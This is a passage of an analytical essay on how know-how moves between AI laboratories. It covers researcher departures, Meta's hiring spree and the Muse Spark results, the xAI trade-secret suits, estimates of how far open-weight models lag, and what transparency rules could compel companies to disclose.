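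These ratios depend on both how fast a company grows and how many people leave. A company that starts the year with N people, grows by a fraction g and hires r people for each departure loses Ng/(r − 1) people. Zeki puts average yearly growth since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. At those rates, Anthropic would have lost about 72 people in 2025 for every 1,000 it had in January, and OpenAI about 206. These estimates are rough because growth in 2025 may have differed from the average, but Anthropic's rate of loss is still well below OpenAI's.

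The investment firm SignalFire (2025) counted how many people hired by AI companies between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, which means between 11% and 20% left each year. For every engineer who left Anthropic for OpenAI, about eight moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was close to eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff.

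Most people who leave AI laboratories stay in the field. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Others founded companies. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, started Ineffable Intelligence, and in August 2026 Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and three senior colleagues left to start Discovery Loop.

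Researchers also follow colleagues to new employers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers joined him there soon afterwards. If AI researchers resemble the Wall Street analysts who kept up their performance when they moved with colleagues, the three should achieve more than they would have if hired separately. But DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the preceding year, so the three may no longer have been working together when they left.

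Zeki also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language and multimodal models, who made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind had two arrivals for each departure, so it would have gained such specialists in number, hiring about 31 for every 19 it lost. Job profiles do not show whether the new hires could replace the leavers, because that depends on how much the leavers knew that nobody had passed on.

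### Between the United States and China

Few established researchers seem to have moved from the United States to China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and who, in 2019, worked at US institutions and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

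Even a small number of returnees can matter, since two of the ten founded start-ups and two took leading roles at large technology companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI in 2023, and its Kimi models are now among the best open-weight models. But Yang returned after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he published his work, and before OpenAI had released a reasoning model. He took home mostly research skill and contacts rather than a frontier company's current recipe.

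DeepSeek depended even less on returning staff. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could establish, 145 had never worked or studied outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Eighty researchers had some US affiliation, and they were the most cited group. The report describes them as carrying American methods home, but an affiliation may be only a year at a university, where someone would learn little about how OpenAI trains its models.

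Chinese companies do sometimes hire directly from frontier companies. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old researcher from OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. But pay generally encourages moves in the opposite direction. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

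### What Meta got for its money

Meta's case comes closest to a natural experiment, in which events change one thing sharply enough for outsiders to compare results before and after. Meta already had money, chips and engineers who had trained several generations of Llama models, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, was far behind the leading models. Meta then hired people who had worked on those models.

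In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg's memo introducing the unit announced 11 researchers from other companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) reports that seven of the 11 came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a hardware start-up.

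The first model followed on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains that the team spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining system, including model design, optimization and data selection. To measure the gain, the team trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law, and compared how much computation the old and new recipes needed to reach the same performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth as much as Llama 4 Maverick's. Meta also said that its reinforcement learning, which is prone to instability at large scale, now improved smoothly. It acknowledged that Muse Spark was still weak at coding and long agentic tasks.

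Independent tests show a similar jump. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. The table gives Meta's scores and some others from the same period.

| Date | Meta's model | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52 | Llama 4 Maverick 18 |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | GPT-5.6 Sol 59, Kimi K3 57 |
| November 2026 | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 65 |

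Only scores in the same row are comparable. The July score is lower than April's, but the technology news site The Decoder calls it an eight-point gain, so Artificial Analysis must have made the index harder in between. It has probably made the index harder again since July.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is a steadier point of comparison. It was ahead of Muse Spark in April, according to eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*, and Muse Spark 1.1 matched it in July. Meta was therefore at least three months behind OpenAI, a year after hiring seven OpenAI researchers. In November Meta trailed the leader by 21 points, but that score excludes its stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, so the true gap may be smaller. The recruits seem to have brought Meta from far behind to fairly close, but it has not caught up.

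It is hard to say how much of even that improvement came from the recruits. The whole field learned a great deal between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, partly from published work. If public progress alone had cut the computation needed for a given performance to a third in that year (an illustrative figure), the new staff, the data and everything else would account for only a further factor of about 3.3. Llama 4 was also a weak starting point, though Meta says that Muse Spark's recipe beat the best base models available for comparison too.

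Meta spent money on more than hiring. It worked with more than 1,000 physicians on health data, gained close ties to a data supplier through its deal with Scale AI, and was building a large new data centre. Existing staff also contributed. Fortune (2026) describes a parallel unit that builds what a memo called a "data engine" for the models, which many observers took for Zuckerberg's hedge against Wang's team failing. The new leaders could also discard the old code, which may have needed authority more than knowledge. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's size, design, data or training methods, so outsiders cannot check which changes mattered.

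The best argument that the recruits mattered is that Meta had spent heavily on chips and engineers before 2025, and Llama 4 was still disappointing. But this argument does not separate the effect of what the recruits knew from the effect of reorganizing around them.

*Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places an OpenAI model eight points above Meta's in July 2026, a year after OpenAI lost the seven researchers. Researchers who leave a laboratory take their knowledge with them, but the colleagues who stay still have their own. If OpenAI's lead had depended on skills that only those seven had, their departure should have hurt it more.

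### Recruits who did not bring the frontier with them

Moonshot's Kimi K3 also scored six points higher than Muse Spark 1.1 in July, so hiring senior staff from the leading laboratories isn't the only way to get close to their performance. Moonshot may have had a different kind of help, since Anthropic accuses it and other companies of training on Claude's outputs.

Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, started with the kind of experience Meta was trying to buy. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 with several senior people from OpenAI. Its Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the index in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Because the model is small, its score does not show what the company could do at full size, but Thinking Machines has not joined the leaders.

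Lack of experience can hardly be the reason. The company reportedly had $1.5 billion in funding, about a tenth of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. It also had trouble keeping its people. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026), an automatically compiled list whose counts do not quite add up, reports that it lost six researchers, four of them to OpenAI, including a co-founder and its chief technology officer. The case suggests that senior recruits are not enough without money and a stable team, but it does not show which of the two the company lacked more.

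### What belongs to the organization

Lambert's account helps explain why the same people might do better in one company than another. In Interconnects, he argues that the group that trains the main model should stay small even as the company grows, ideally small enough to share a room. Companies can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but not to make the final choice of design and data, because someone has to fit all the proposed improvements into the year's few large pretraining runs. A company may therefore do plenty of good research and still fail to combine the results.

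He also thinks that leaders have to listen to the engineers running experiments, who find out first what works. Leaders who make technical decisions against that evidence will sometimes be lucky, but they set a bad precedent. Laboratories should expect failed runs and not overreact to them. They should also keep the engineers who build tools close to the researchers, because the tools have to suit the next model and only the researchers can describe it.

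A recruit can repeat all this advice on her first day, but her new employer will still lack the tools. It may also have managers who insist on getting their own team's work into the model, which Lambert lists among the common ways to fail. Before the 2025 hiring, he wrote that Meta had wonderful talent and resources but was still looking for the right culture. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's staff felt "whiplashed" as Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the organization, which suggests that hiring new people did not give Meta that culture.

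Lambert's evidence for this is thin. He names no sources, and he partly infers good culture from good models, so using culture to explain the models is circular. His figures from his own work are firmer. He helped to build Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the non-profit Ai2, between July and November 2024. The team evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models and ran about 80% of its experiments on the smallest size, 8 billion parameters. He estimates that a team working on such models all year round would have finished a month sooner, because starting up takes time. By that estimate, the team lost a month to reassembling, even though its members already had the skills. More than 20 people developed Tülu's approach, but he thinks two to four focused engineers could apply it now that it is public.

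### The xAI lawsuits

Companies sometimes sue when employees leave, and the complaints show which knowledge the companies think they can claim as trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, filed two such lawsuits in 2025.

xAI filed the first suit in August against Xuechen Li, one of its earliest engineers. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarizes the complaint. Li sold about $7 million of company shares and resigned three days later. According to xAI, he then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it. xAI asked the court to stop him from working at OpenAI.

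In September xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time had taken confidential information, including source code. OpenAI argued in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or even knew about any trade secret.

Judge Rita Lin agreed and dismissed the case on 24 February 2026, but gave xAI a chance to rewrite its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote (quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft*, 2026). She thought xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees", but the company had sued only OpenAI (heise online, *No plausible claim*). In March she refused xAI a six-month pause to look for more evidence, because it should have investigated before suing.

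The rewritten complaint focused on how OpenAI recruited Li, who gave a presentation as a candidate. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in his presentation. xAI had claimed that questions about where Li would fit best were attempts to get secrets out of him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes Lin as writing that accepting this claim could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work".

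Lin decided the case on what xAI alleged, before any trial, so the ruling does not establish that no secrets reached OpenAI. It also does not decide the separate suit against Li. Nobody seems to have reported a verdict or settlement in that suit, so the claim that Li admitted to theft is still xAI's account.

### Secrets and skill

US federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, written for Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that handles trade-secret cases, argues that model weights and private training methods easily qualify. A worker's general skill and experience do not qualify, and she may use them for any employer.

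In practice, a trade-secret claim depends largely on whether the employer can say what the secret is. While the case against OpenAI was still open, Lin planned to set a deadline for xAI to add secrets to its list, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026). A company can list a data mixture or a learning-rate schedule, and the law protects it even if the engineer carries it only in her memory. But the company cannot list the ability to tell a harmless jump in the loss from a serious one. Nor can it list knowledge it is unaware of having, such as the effect of the old script in the first section's example, which happened to delete badly translated pages. The company can sue over the files if an engineer copies the folder that contains the script, but it has no secret to identify if she simply prefers to clean data the same way at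 her next job.

Trade-secret law gives the most protection to knowledge that is easy to write down, while tacit knowledge mostly moves freely between employers. Some knowledge falls in between, such as an engineer's memory that a promising method failed, which can save a new employer months of work. That memory can count as a trade secret, but her old company would have to prove that the new employer skipped an experiment because of what she said.

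Proving use is hard even for ordinary secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that if its case had survived, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI used what Li or the others took. Use of a stolen data mixture is harder to prove than use of a stolen car part, which is visible in the car, because the mixture slightly affects billions of parameters and a rival could have arrived at a similar one by itself.

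### Attempts to slow the flow

Since lawsuits offer limited help, companies try to keep people from leaving. Altman responded to Meta's hiring by telling staff that OpenAI was reviewing pay and that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", Semafor reports. Anthropic's record gives his claim some support. It refused to match Meta's largest offers in 2025, yet hired 22 people that year for each one who left. But its staff also held shares that were rising fast in value, so money as well as mission gave them reason to stay. SignalFire's retention figures cannot settle the matter, because they mostly cover the period before Meta's offers.

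Companies also use contracts to keep researchers. Fortune (2025) mentions strict non-competes, and long notice periods have a similar effect. California, where most of the leading companies are, does not enforce non-competes, but that limit does not apply in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Delaying a researcher's move reduces the value of the facts they know more than the value of their skill. If a detail of a training recipe loses half its value every six months, a year's wait removes three-quarters of it, while the ability to spot faults in a training run will probably be worth nearly as much as before. DeepMind's falling ratio of arrivals to departures suggests that contracts have not stopped its staff from leaving, although more might have left without them.

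Another method is to let fewer people know each secret. Suppose 7% of staff leave each year, 60% of those go to direct rivals, and everyone decides independently. If 100 people know a secret, the chance that at least one takes it to a rival that year is 1 − (1 − 0.042)¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If only five know it, the chance is about 19%. Limiting access should therefore protect facts well, at least against departures. But it also restricts the free exchange that Lambert considers essential, since people cannot build on results they are not allowed to see. He accepts that some restrictions are inevitable when the best employees know so much, but advises companies to keep them to a minimum.

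Restricting publication can have a similar drawback. In 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, says DeepMind's staffing figures worsened over the same period, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have removed one of the main attractions of working there. Nolan also heard current and former staff blame rivals' offers, low morale and the shift from open-ended research to products, so the embargo may have played only a small part. But withholding papers protects little if it causes the researchers who would have written them to leave.

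In May 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that China now required some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before travelling abroad. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the controls began at DeepSeek earlier in the year, and employers ask senior researchers to hand in their passports. In March the authorities also barred two founders of Manus from leaving China while officials examined the AI start-up's $2 billion sale to Meta.

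It is too early to measure the effects of China's travel limits. They can stop a researcher from taking a job in California, and perhaps from talking too freely at a conference. But Chinese researchers also learn at conferences what others are doing, and a country that is behind gains more from such talk than it loses. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the measures could backfire. The 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in the United States now have one more reason not to go back, since they might not be able to leave again.

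## What published documents can and cannot show about the size of the gap

Staff moves and lawsuits show that know-how moves between laboratories, but they don't show how large the leaders' advantage is. Analysts often try to estimate that advantage from what developers publish. They list what open recipes contain and what closed laboratories withhold, then quantify the difference.

Neither list is complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The list of withheld items is even less reliable, because it can include only what outsiders have heard about or guessed.

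Analysts usually express the value of each item in compute, the amount of computation a developer needs to reach a given result. A technique that gets the same result from half the computation has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. If gains multiply, the closed laboratory's total advantage is

G = T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₙ × D × R,

where G is how many times more compute a documents-only builder needs. Each T is the gain from one undisclosed technique that outsiders can name, perhaps because a former employee mentioned it. D is the gain from better data, and R is the residual, the part of the gap left over once the analyst has counted every named cause.

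### An eightfold gap with a few named causes

Suppose, using invented figures, that a closed laboratory needs one eighth of the compute needed by a builder working only from published documents, and that the techniques outsiders can name account for a factor of 2. That leaves a factor of 8 / 2 = 4 unexplained. It may come from the engineers' tacit skill, better data, secret methods that outsiders haven't guessed, or measurement error. The table gives four of the many combinations that fit.

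| Explanation | Tacit skill | Data | Unguessed methods | Measurement error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill alone | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Data alone | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A little of everything | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | about 4 |
| Data and secrets, with the true gap twice as large | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

In every row, the builder would read the same documents and measure the same eightfold gap. More documents would help estimate some of the columns. If the laboratory released its data, the builder could train on it and measure the gain, and if someone leaked a method, it would count as a named technique. But no document states how much skill contributed. An analyst can get that figure only by dividing out everything else, so it absorbs every error in the estimates of the other causes.

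Those mistakes can be large. If the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 16, and the named techniques could account for a factor of 1.5 to 3, the leftover factor is between 1.3 and 10.7.

### Large residuals without secrets

Residuals of this size appear even where most methods are public. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The techniques they tested or valued from other papers explained a factor of about 3,360, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. They suggest that the rest may come from data selection, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations, or errors in their own extrapolation. Better engineering skill may also have contributed, but a leftover factor of 4 is not enough to establish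 that.

Their experiments also show why it is hard to estimate the combined gain from a list of techniques. When they measured the gains one at a time and multiplied them, they got a factor of 21.7, but combining the techniques in one model gave only 7.9. If the named techniques in the eightfold example overlapped to the same degree (on a logarithmic scale), they would account for a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2, and the unexplained factor would rise from 4 to 5.

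A technique's value can also change with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older network, the LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach one target loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which the mixture-of-experts design is worth a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. He wants AI companies to publish the data that would settle how much a technique's value depends on scale. Until they do, an analyst who tests a withheld technique on a small model may miss most of its value at the frontier.

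Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence that they are right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates in which the compute or cost needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Two are about training and the third is about the cost of running finished models, so they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI warns that changing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could shift them by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data.

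Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used statistics rather than a list of techniques. For 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, they related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, to training compute, release period and developer. Their "secret sauce" is how much better a developer's models score than their compute and release period would predict. This measure combines the effects of good datasets, fine-tuning methods, stronger models used as teachers, and engineering skill, so it has the same problem as the factor of 4.

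The estimates for closed companies are also very imprecise. Mertens and colleagues' figures for OpenAI imply that it used compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers. But the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79 times, and the study's compute figures for many closed models are outsiders' guesses.

Models from the same company also varied widely. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects models built for different purposes. But a company can presumably use much the same skills on all the models it trains in a given year. If its own models differ this much, a fourfold difference between two companies is weak evidence that one has better engineers.

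### The same report in different hands

A disclosure-based estimate assumes that every reader can use a published technique, so it overstates what a novice team can do with a full report. Suppose the laboratory in the example publishes everything behind its eightfold advantage. The estimate would then show no gap, but a novice team that could use only enough of the report to double its efficiency would still be a quarter as efficient as the laboratory.

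Conversely, the estimate overstates the gap when expert teams read thin reports, because they can work out some of the missing techniques themselves. Suppose the laboratory discloses techniques worth only a factor of 2, which by this estimate leaves its readers a quarter as efficient as the laboratory. An experienced team might work out another factor of 2 and end up half as efficient, ahead of the novices who had the full report. The teams that followed AlphaFold 2 and o1 within months were in roughly this position.

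Training on a closed model's outputs can also hide missing know-how. A builder that trains on a rival's worked answers gets some of the benefit of the rival's reinforcement learning without learning how to run it. Epoch AI thinks this practice, loosely called distillation, may cut the compute needed several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. It can require little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Claude.

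If distillation improves efficiency by a factor of 3, a builder whose own methods are eight times less efficient will appear only 2.7 times less efficient. The missing know-how matters again when the builder wants to go beyond its teacher model, or when the closed company stops selling access to its best models. Distillation cannot hide all of the missing know-how, though. Epoch AI notes that a builder who wants a model to reason well on many kinds of task probably still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

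Followers can also buy some of what they lack. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the leading US laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, and that fast followers buy them later at a steep discount. He thinks people who attribute Chinese models' progress mainly to distillation overlook this. An analyst who sees a follower catch up may credit engineering skill for progress that came from buying these environments later, at a lower price.

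### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between open-weight and closed models is easier to measure than the gap in know-how. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figure, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

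The measured lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a longer cycle, in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others then work out how it did so. They found that the time open models took to catch up halved with each new era, from early scaling to reasoning models to agents.

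Epoch AI averaged the lag between open-weight and closed models over every day from January to late May 2026 and got four months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones, and closed companies do not always release their best models.

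The lag also varies by task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), reports a longer lag in computer security. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the UK government's estimate of four to seven months for the same field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in judging photographs of furniture assembly. Lambert expects open models to struggle most in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is more private than it is for code.

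None of these figures measures know-how directly, since a developer can be late because it has fewer chips, worse data or less skill. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10²⁴ operations to train and, much more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6×10²⁵.

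Taken literally, these numbers imply that Moonshot was eleven times as efficient as OpenAI had been less than six months earlier. Few people would conclude that Moonshot had better engineers. It could learn from half a year of public progress, it may have trained on a rival's outputs, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be badly wrong. Similar explanations are possible when the closed company appears more efficient.

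### Two and a half months

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, writing with a co-author credited as Anders, estimates the value of inside information without listing techniques. He imagines choosing between a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with its inside access, and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know some number of months from now. He would value the two equally if the crystal ball showed him about 2.5 months ahead. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar, though he would like someone to survey them properly.

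The post is about knowledge useful for making AI safe, which limits what it can show about training. Shlegeris ranks algorithms and model design as the least important kind of inside information, partly because he thinks such details rarely affect safety. A company trying to build a rival model would rank them much higher. Shlegeris is also well connected and hears plenty of gossip and occasionally what seem to be leaks, so the gap would be larger for someone who relied on published documents.

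But he also claims more broadly that AI companies do not have much "secret sauce". His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He concedes in a footnote that many of these models probably learned from closed models' outputs, so the gap in scores understates the gap in methods.

Readers raised several objections. One wrote that passive access to everything inside a laboratory is less useful than running your own experiments and learning from them. The crystal ball leaves out this objection, the one closest to tacit knowledge, because a person can learn facts from a crystal ball but can't practise with it. Another reader had the impression that laboratories have kept many trade secrets from outside researchers and could not reconcile this with the small lag. That reader offered three explanations: distillation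 may matter more than Shlegeris thinks, the open models may be worse than they look, or the secrets may not matter much.

A third reader argued that open-weight developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks and take less care to keep test questions out of their training data, so their lag on other tasks is longer. But the reader agreed that companies have few secret techniques, and attributed most of their lead to compute and cleaner testing.

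The secrets that Shlegeris names were kept only for a time. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the best balance between model size and training data before DeepMind published it. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 quiet for about ten months, and Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew it. In both cases outsiders could use the idea once they had it. But people remember secrets that eventually came out, so these examples can't show how many others remain.

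### Compute, and what it takes to use it

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that compute matters most. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Followers could invent better methods, imitate the leaders or train on their outputs, but each of these narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

Epoch AI doubts that invention closes the gap, because testing ideas takes compute too. Imitation works in both directions, because a leader can also easily copy a follower that publishes its weights and methods. Distillation helps followers more, but Epoch AI thinks the gain is probably less than a factor of ten.

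MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that imitation has not removed the need to experiment, but the reason is unclear. The two companies may be rediscovering what the leaders left out, adapting known methods to different chips, or testing ideas of their own. Frontier companies also spend most of their compute on experiments, even though they have no one ahead of them to copy, so experiment budgets alone can't measure missing know-how.

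Mertens and colleagues also give compute the largest role. They attribute 88% of the performance of the best model in their last period to scale, up from 77% in the first. However, their data exclude reasoning models and therefore some of the most important recent techniques.

Attributing performance to compute is also difficult because large clusters are hard to run. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Jordan Schneider asks whether a government that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails for months would have all it needed. Shawn Wang, one of his guests, replies that it would still lack expertise, gained through experience, in managing huge groups of chips, some of it specific to the data centre that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. If only skilled teams can use the largest clusters well, a statistical model's estimate of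 the effect of compute will include some of the effect of their skill.

Wang's point is plausible, but at the time he also thought the gap between open and closed models was widening. By the end of 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 had passed the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek had either acquired the expertise needed to do this or found a way to do it without that expertise.

### Experiments that could isolate skill

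To measure tacit skill, researchers would have to hold the documents fixed and vary the people. One design would give several novice teams and several experienced ones the same complete recipe, data and chips. Each team would train a model to a set loss without using any closed model's outputs, and the researchers would count all the compute it used, including failed runs. Because every team would have the data and the laboratory's full files, missing data or unpublished written details could not explain a difference between them.

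But experienced teams may also contain more capable people. A second design avoids this problem by randomly assigning novice teams to work alone or with a consultant who has trained such a model. Some teams should instead get an equally good engineer who has never trained one, since any extra expert might help. The researchers could also record everything the consultant says and give the transcript to other novice teams. If the transcript helps as much as the consultant did, the missing knowledge could be written down but hadn't been. If it helps less, some of that knowledge may be impossible to write down, although the transcript might also help less because it answers another team's questions.

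Such a trial would need many teams. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

teams, where σ is the spread of results on a logarithmic scale and δ is the difference to detect. If teams varied as much as models from the same company do in Mertens and colleagues' data, σ would be about 0.63 in powers of ten. Detecting a fourfold difference (δ = 0.60) would then take about 17 teams per group, and a twofold difference about 70. Teams with the same goal and equipment would probably vary less, so these numbers are on the high side.

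Even so, researchers could afford the trial only with small models, which might never show faults like those in Marin 32B and SmolLM3. Replacing the human teams with AI agents, as in the PaperRepro experiments, would be much cheaper, but agents have been trained on much of the public literature, so they aren't novices. A company could run a more realistic version by giving new employees the full archive for a month before letting some of them talk to the people who wrote it.

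### What a transparency rule can compel

These experiments would help show what disclosure rules can achieve, because a law can require a company to hand over documents but not skill.

| Result | Likely meaning | Implication for transparency rules |
|---|---|---|
| Novices do as well as experienced teams | The documents are enough | Regulators can learn most of what they need by reading, but publication gives the method to anyone with enough chips |
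| Novices do worse, but a transcript of the consultant's advice closes the gap | The missing knowledge was unwritten | Rules should let officials question engineers and see records of failed runs |
| Only the consultant in person closes the gap | The missing knowledge is largely skill | Regulators need experienced staff, and publication mainly helps experienced rivals |
| Every team remains well behind the laboratory | The files were incomplete, or the laboratory has skills that the consultant lacked | Rules should include checks that a disclosure is complete |

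Many transparency proposals would not require companies to disclose training recipes. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) recommends that the US government require more information about companies' most capable internal systems, including how companies use and protect them. It also recommends that government evaluators test models earlier in development. Officials can learn from such tests that a model is dangerous without knowing how to train one.

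OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on the same private text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders could see this acceleration but could not reproduce it, because OpenAI did not publish the recipes behind the results.

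A single figure can miss important progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A rule that required only pretraining loss would have missed this difference, so regulators would also need results from after post-training.

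Skill matters more when officials judge a company's methods, for example whether its safety training is likely to work. Shlegeris considers this the most important knowledge that insiders have and outsiders lack. A regulator that receives the full training logs but has never trained a model is in the same position as the novice team with the full report. It could hire people who have done the work, but it would compete with the companies for them. It could also require engineers to answer questions, which would bring out some of what nobody had written down if someone at the regulator knew what to ask.
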